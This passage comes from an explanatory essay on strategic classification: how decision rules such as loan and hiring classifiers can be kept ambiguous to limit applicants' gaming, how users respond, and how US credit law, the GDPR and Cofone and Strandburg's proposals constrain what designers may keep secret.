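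In the interview example, the ordinary bonus would be 1. Someone in group C is 0.2 below the threshold, so this bonus would put her 0.8 above it, and her loss would be 1.8. Under the new loss, she gets no bonus because she won't move, so she stays 0.2 below the threshold and her loss is 0.8. Group B will move, so its members keep the full bonus of 1.

Calculating the exact bonus during training would be too hard, so Hikri and Rosenfeld use an approximation that replaces the effective boundary's rounded corners with sharp ones. An applicant with 2.2 on both tests is 1.13 away from having 3 on both, so she would not move. But she is only 0.8 short on each test taken separately, so the approximation treats her as if she would move.

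In one set of experiments, the approximate loss was exact for 55% of points and off by 13% of the average loss for the rest. The approximation tended to get worse with more rules. With three features and seven rules, it was exact for 29% of points.

### Results with simulated users

Hikri and Rosenfeld simulated all user behaviour, and their simulated users always assumed the worst. The results therefore show how well the training works if real users behave the same way.

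They began with artificial data that have two features.

| Training method | Rules in the published set | Strategic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores gaming | 1 | 62.9% |
| Standard strategic training | 1 | 88.4% |
| Joint training | 2 | 94.5% |
| Joint training | 3 | 99.2% |

When the set had three rules, the method used the same real rule as the training that ignored gaming, so the whole improvement from 62.9% to 99.2% came from the other two rules, which kept unqualified people from moving. But Hikri and Rosenfeld had labelled the data using three lines, in a pattern that three rules can reproduce almost exactly. The experiment confirms that training can find such a set when one exists.

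Hikri and Rosenfeld next drew qualified and unqualified people from two overlapping normal distributions with two to five features. These data also favor ambiguity, because they deliberately gave unqualified people more varied features to amplify its effect. Accuracy generally increased as the set grew from one rule to seven. The social burden first fell and then rose moderately, so a regulator that cared about burden would want a set of intermediate size. The burden can fall even though extra rules make a guarantee harder to get, because the designer also changes the real rule.

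The third experiment used census data from Alabama to predict whether someone has a job. Each run used 9,000 people, about half of them employed, and seven features such as age, education and marital status. The designer published a range for each weight, and the regulator limited how wide the ranges could be.

As the limit on ambiguity loosened, joint training became more accurate and then levelled off. The ranges it chose stopped widening at about the same point, so it left some of the permitted ambiguity unused. When the limit was very tight, it did no better than a baseline that trained a rule for full transparency and added ambiguity afterwards. Hikri and Rosenfeld think this is because the joint problem is harder to optimise.

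The baseline's accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than guessing, as the limit loosened. This is probably because the rule relied on qualified people moving to meet it, as in Ghalme and colleagues' experiments, and wide ranges put the guarantee out of their reach. However, the baseline had to use the widest ranges the regulator allowed. A designer with such a rule could avoid the loss by publishing it, so the comparison mainly concerns designers that want or need to withhold something.

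Joint training also generally led to a much lower social burden than the baseline, although models with similar accuracy could have very different burdens. The costs of changing features in this experiment are artificial. Simulated users could change their age or citizenship as well as their education, and Hikri and Rosenfeld set the overall cost so that roughly 10–40% of them changed their features.

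### If some applicants gamble

Suppose some applicants for the coding job think the two tests are equally likely and act on those odds. Those in group C will raise their algorithms score by 0.2 for a 50% chance of a job. Those in group B already have a 50% chance because they are good at problem-solving, and they won't raise their algorithms score by 0.8 for the other 50%. The real test is on algorithms, so of these applicants, the firm hires those in group C and rejects those in group B.

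The firm then classifies only half of the gamblers correctly, so if a share g of each group gambles, its accuracy is 1 − g/2. Once more than half of applicants gamble, the firm would do better to announce the algorithms test, which gives 75% accuracy.

Applicants who dislike ambiguity can still gamble on which test the firm will use. Suppose an applicant in group C thinks the chance of an algorithms test is between 30% and 70%, and judges each option by its worst odds, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory. Raising her algorithms score gives her at least a 30% chance of the job for effort worth 0.2 of the job's value, so she raises it. Someone in group B with the same beliefs stays put, because that gives her at least a 30% chance, while climbing would leave her with only 0.2 of the job's value. For the firm's plan to work, people in group C must think the chance of an algorithms test could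 be below 20%, and people in group B must think the same of a problem-solving test.

Experiments give limited support to such extreme caution. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018), in *Ambiguity aversion is not universal*, found that people disliked unknown odds when they had a moderate chance of winning something, but not generally when the chance was low or they could lose money. An earlier version of the study, *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception* (2015), had more than 500 participants. In urn experiments by Voorhoeve and co-authors, the assumption that people treat unknown odds as equal, as the gamblers above do, predicted choices substantially better than worst-case reasoning did.

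Some evidence also supports pessimism. Daniel Chen, in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, notes that in most urn experiments somebody else knows the odds, so people may simply be avoiding a bet against a better-informed party. When Chen removed this difference in information but kept the odds unknown, participants preferred the ambiguous bet. A designer does know more than its users, so users may be warier of its announcement than of an urn. None of these experiments involved classifiers, so they don't show how many loan or job applicants would gamble.

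Hikri and Rosenfeld acknowledge that users might have probabilities in mind, but point out that the designer couldn't observe them. They say their model suits people who will work for a guarantee and don't want to rely on luck.

Applicants who consider only the worst case can sometimes protect themselves by choosing at random. Suppose the designer names a rule and its opposite as the two possibilities, and an applicant is 0.4 away from the boundary between them. Whichever side she chooses, she is certain to be rejected in the worst case. If she tosses a coin to decide whether to cross, she has a 50% chance of acceptance under either rule for an average effort of 0.2, which is better than staying put. Dütting and colleagues prove that an ambiguous pay contract gives the employer no advantage if workers can randomise like this. Their proof doesn't cover classifiers, and a coin wouldn't help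 group C, for whom one of the two tests is too hard to prepare for.

### If applicants compare results

The published set can also stop working because people find out which rule is real. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested this with pessimistic simulated users on data about card fraud, borrowers in financial distress and house prices. The designer published two decision trees, one of them real. Users told each other their results and ruled out a tree once the probability that it was the real one fell below 5%.

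On the fraud data, users eventually identified the real tree just by sharing results, and accuracy fell to what it would have been if the designer had published that tree. On the other two datasets, they learned nothing this way. Pessimists either move to a point that both trees accept or don't move, so they may never reach a point where the trees disagree. But when each user had a 5% chance of deliberately moving to such a point to see the result, users identified the tree on all three datasets and the benefit of ambiguity disappeared.

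A designer kept its advantage when it announced that it would choose randomly between two trees and made a new draw for each user. This worked because, as with the lender's public lottery, there was no result for users to find out beforehand.

In the interview example, nobody needs to experiment to find out what the test was on. When an applicant with 3 in algorithms and 0 in problem-solving gets hired, the people she knows can infer that it was on algorithms. The firm could use the same announcement again next year only if it might really switch tests, or if applicants don't talk to each other.

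### Holding the designer to its set

All of this assumes that the published set contains the real rule. Users can check this only in part, as with a published range. The designer could use a rule outside the set that also accepts everyone in the common region, or apply different rules to different people, and no single user would notice.

*Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) studies this kind of cheating by auctioneers. It calls an auction credible if the auctioneer has no reason to break the rules in ways that no single bidder can detect. An ambiguity set gives the designer a lot of room for such cheating, because users aren't supposed to know which rule the designer is using.

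The designer could give the rule to someone they trust, but that person might leak it. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells the story of how Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for a manuscript to compare with a publisher's offer, and the lawyer told the publisher the price.

Canetti and colleagues show that a designer can replace the lawyer with zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove that a statement is true without revealing why. The designer first publishes a string of numbers that fixes the rule without revealing it, along with a proof that the rule has certain properties. With each decision, the designer publishes a proof that the decision follows from that rule. The guarantees depend on standard assumptions about which calculations are too hard for computers.

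A lender could use this method to prove that its weights are within the published ranges and that it applies the same weights to everyone. Applicants could then hold the lender to rules within those ranges without knowing which one it uses. They could still work out the rule by comparing results, however, because the proofs don't hide what the decisions reveal.

A proof also does not show that the designer might have chosen any of the other rules. In the interview example, a problem-solving test would make the firm reject group A, so it would be right only 75% of the time after applicants responded. Applicants who know whom the firm wants to hire can therefore infer that the test will be on algorithms. Group C then raises its score by 0.2, and accuracy falls from 100% to 75%.

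For this reason, Dütting and colleagues consider only sets of contracts that all give the employer the same profit once the worker has done what the employer wants. They took this condition from *The Design of Ambiguous Mechanisms* (di Tillio, Kos and Messner, 2017), which showed that a seller can profit by hiding features of a sales mechanism it has committed to. In Dütting and colleagues' model, the condition doesn't reduce what the employer can earn, because the employer can scale down the more generous contracts until all the contracts pay the same on average.

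A classifier has no payments to scale down. The lender's range from 0.8 to 1.5 still meets the condition because every threshold in it is equally accurate, but a range of thresholds can't bend the boundary. Rules that test different things can bend it, but they meet the condition only if they happen to make the same number of mistakes after users have responded. Hikri and Rosenfeld's training method doesn't require the rules to be equally accurate.

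## Legal limits on what a designer may keep secret

Some laws limit what a designer can keep secret by giving people a right to know why a decision went against them. The regulator in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model similarly limits how vague the designer can be.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the US

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau requires US lenders to explain refusals. Its *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant that it has turned her down. The lender must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

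The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons the lender gives her to be factors it actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of her car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can just list "length of residence."

Lenders have some choice about how to pick the reasons. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for her debts and 10 for length of residence. The average scores are 22 and 18 among applicants who barely pass, and 35 and 20 among all applicants. The lender may compare her with those who barely pass, which makes length of residence her biggest shortfall, or with all applicants, which makes it her debts.

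The notice lists features but not their weights or the threshold. An applicant who reads "length of residence" still has to guess how many years are enough, and in Ghalme and colleagues' model, guessing slightly too low can waste all her effort.

The duty also rules out some of the schemes in earlier sections. A lender couldn't hide a feature like the glasses in Wang and colleagues' hiring model, because it would have to tell applicants if it refused them for lacking that feature. (US employers have no such duty, according to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, though the law forbids them to rely on characteristics such as ethnicity.) If a lender announced that it would score either savings or credit history without saying which, it would have to tell refused applicants which one it had scored. A lender could still publish a range for its threshold, since the notice doesn't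 have to mention the threshold.

The CFPB commentary on Regulation B still included the duty to give reasons after amendments to the regulation took effect on July 21, 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) doesn't list that duty among the three principal changes.

### Explaining automated decisions in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer, without human involvement, makes a decision that significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what this right means for credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

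A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. An Austrian court disagreed, but another court then had to decide exactly what the company had to disclose to her. That court's expert recommended giving her the formula and the value she got for each factor. The expert also recommended showing her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the calculation.

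According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that had assessed a woman's credit automatically must explain to her, in a way she can understand, which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

An explanation of that last kind can reveal more than a US refusal notice. If an applicant with a score of 0.9 learns that another 0.1 would have got her the loan, she knows the threshold is 1. A lender that had published a range of 0.8 to 1.5 for the threshold could then no longer keep the exact value secret from applicants.

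If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when access would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general exclusion. A lender that feared gaming would probably have to argue that its rule was a trade secret. In spring 2026, *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* cited the judgment as an example of giving a trusted third party access to protected information.

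### When disclosure makes gaming possible

In 2019, Cofone and Strandburg proposed a test for whether disclosure would lead to harmful gaming. It has three questions.

1. How closely do the features in the rule track what the designer ideally wants to measure?
2. How easily can people change those features?
3. Would the changes lead to wrong decisions?

Suppose a lender marks down applicants who are using most of their credit limit. High use is a loose sign of financial trouble, because some people put all their spending on a card and pay it off every month. An applicant can also change it easily by borrowing from a friend to pay down her card the day before she applies. If she runs the balance up again afterwards, she is no more likely to repay the loan than before, and the lender may approve her by mistake. Revealing this feature could therefore lead to gaming.

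Some applicants might respond by paying off their debts for good, which is improvement. Others who always pay in full might pay a few days early so that a high balance doesn't wrongly count against them. Cofone and Strandburg treat this error correction as a benefit of disclosure.

The length of an applicant's credit history loosely predicts whether she will repay, and she can't backdate a new account to make it longer. A lender can therefore reveal with little risk that it uses this feature, unless the lender also counts accounts that belong to someone else.

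The test works best for one feature at a time, because a lender that truthfully says it ignores savings may lead applicants to open extra credit cards instead. Secrecy isn't necessarily better when there is a risk of gaming. The firm in the hiring model could gain by publishing even though every applicant gamed the published feature.

### Gaming as a pretext

Designers also have reasons of their own to prefer secrecy. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), Cofone and Strandburg argue that people who make important decisions about others are agents of the public. An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, who can't fully see what the agent is doing. Government agencies are the obvious case, but Cofone and Strandburg include private lenders and employers, because laws such as those against discrimination require these firms to serve public aims as well as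 their own. They acknowledge that the proper extent of such duties is contentious and don't try to settle it, so someone who thinks a private lender owes the public very little could reject their starting point.

A designer's interests can differ from the public's. Amazon once trained a CV-screening system on its own past hiring, which had favoured men, and the system disadvantaged women. Overlooking some qualified women does little harm to a firm with plenty of good applicants, but it denies those women the chance of a job.

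A firm that decides what to disclose has reason to prefer secrecy, because disclosure can expose it to lawsuits, bad publicity and competition, while most of the benefits go to other people. A firm that wants secrecy so that it can keep cutting corners is unlikely to say so, but it can say that applicants would game the system. Strandburg recalls in NYU Law's *Inner Workings* that she and Cofone felt "sometimes this gaming argument was being used as an excuse".

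This argument concerns designers' incentives to exaggerate the risk and doesn't establish how often they do so. In some cases in Wang and colleagues' model, a firm really would lose by publishing. Outsiders need some way to tell whether a firm's objection to disclosure is sincere.

### Error rates as a trigger for disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose starting with the rule's error profile, meaning how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects people in each group. An overall error rate can obscure large differences between groups. If a rule is right for 97% of group A and 65% of group B, and 22% of applicants are in group B, its overall error rate is only 10%.

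Under the proposal in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, disclosure would happen in stages.

1. The designer publishes the error profile, the share of each group that it accepts, and how it estimated the errors.
2. If one group suffers many more errors, or one kind of error is much more common without an obvious reason, regulators or courts presume that the designer isn't serving the public. The designer can rebut this by justifying the pattern. For instance, giving food aid to some families who don't need it may be better than denying it to some who do.
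3. If the justification fails, the designer has to reveal more about the rule.

A designer that can't produce an error profile fails the minimum standard, and policymakers might ban its rule. Sometimes error rates are unavailable. A lender, for example, often can't tell how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In such cases, Cofone and Strandburg suggest using acceptance rates by group. A difference in acceptance rates is weaker evidence, since it can also reflect real differences in how many people qualify.

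A lender's error profile also helps to test its claim that gaming is its main worry. Gaming causes wrongful acceptances, so the claim is less believable if the lender already tolerates many of them. If the lender makes few wrongful acceptances but many wrongful rejections, the claim is more plausible, but disclosure could also help many qualified people to correct the lender's mistakes.

Cofone and Strandburg also say that very accurate rules are usually hard to game, because their features are closely tied to what the designer cares about. They would presume such a rule safe to publish unless the designer can explain why it is fragile. The models give reason to doubt this. In the first section's loan example, a threshold of 2 is perfectly accurate if nobody responds to it, but publishing it reduces accuracy to 75%. In Kenya, disclosure did the most damage to the rule for phone activity,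 which was by far the most accurate of the three. The errors a rule makes while secret don't show how it will perform once people can see it, so the designer's estimate of how easily people can manipulate the features matters too.

US credit regulators are now less interested in differences between groups. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), under the amended rule the federal law on equal credit opportunity doesn't make lenders liable for disparate impact, meaning harm to a protected group from a practice that looks neutral. The CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Cofone and Strandburg would treat group differences as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of illegal discrimination, so their proposal doesn't depend on disparate-impact liability, though it would need a regulator willing to ask those questions.

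### Different information for different audiences

In most models in this field, the designer discloses information only to users, but a real designer can tell an auditor things that it doesn't tell applicants. The table summarises how the proposals in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* could apply to a lender.

| Audience | What it could do with information | Main risk | What it could receive |
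|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Improve, or correct errors | Gaming | Features that are hard to game |
| The public | Demand a better rule | Applicants and competitors are also members of the public | Error profile, results by group, sources of data |
| Auditors, agencies and courts | Examine the design | They may have interests of their own | Code and the full rule, in confidence |
| Competitors | Develop a better rule | Copying work that they didn't pay for | Details that patents or copyright protect, or details released in stages |

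A company has a weak case for keeping a rule from competitors when the government has already paid it to develop the rule, because it doesn't need secrecy to recover its costs. In private markets, secrecy may last longer than the investment justifies. Competitors can buy a rival's machine and take it apart, but they can't easily reconstruct a lender's rule because its decisions are scattered among thousands of applicants.

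Confidential oversight is useful when publication would cause gaming, but the overseers need oversight too. Cofone and Strandburg recommend paying attention to who funds the auditors, and suggest that users' representatives should perhaps have a legal duty of loyalty to the users. Canetti and colleagues' zero-knowledge proofs could confirm that a lender applies the same rule to everyone, but a person would still have to judge whether the rule was good.

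Disclosing a classifier only to an auditor doesn't tell applicants what to aim for, so it doesn't reduce the price of opacity.

### Tax audits and fraud detection

Secrecy is easiest to defend when the people who want to know the rule are trying to break the law. Cofone and Strandburg quote the legal scholar William Stuntz, who wrote in 2006 that there was "something deeply crazy" about publicly debating police tactics while terrorists listened. They also quote researchers who warned that if a platform published its algorithm, the harm from helping spammers and hackers might outweigh the benefit of detecting unfair discrimination. Reddit, for example, published most of its code but kept secret the part that protects its voting system from spam bots.

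Lazear's argument about hidden patrols strengthens the case. Suppose a tax office can audit one return in ten, cheating saves a taxpayer 100, and an audit costs a cheat 1,500. If taxpayers know only the overall audit rate, cheating costs them 150 on average, more than the 100 it saves, so they file honestly. If the office publishes the rule it uses to pick returns, nine in ten taxpayers know they can cheat safely, and some of the others may be able to change their returns to avoid an audit.

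Honest taxpayers lose little from this secrecy. The rules for what they owe are public, and they can comply without knowing how the office selects returns for audit. A qualified loan applicant, by contrast, may have to know the threshold to reach it. An audit can also clear someone the selection rule wrongly picked, whereas a loan refusal is often final.

Cofone and Strandburg agree that a secret rule is sometimes the best available. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, they describe a gang that always meets at the same hideout. Visiting the hideout is an excellent sign of membership, but if the gang learns that the police are watching, it can move or invite outsiders to parties there. Cofone and Strandburg would still make the designer explain why it can't find an equally accurate rule that would still work once published. They also suggest that an oversight body could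 examine the secret rule, much as magistrates review warrant requests.

They would also still publish error profiles and results by group, which they say pose no legitimate concern about gaming. That claim is too strong for tax audits. Suppose the office audits 2% of returns in one half of the country and 18% in the other. If it publishes these rates, people in the first half will learn that cheating costs them only 30 on average, and they will all cheat. Auditing 10% in both halves would deter everyone, even with the rates published. But if the office had a good reason to audit one half more, it would have to show the rates to an overseer in confidence instead of publishing them.
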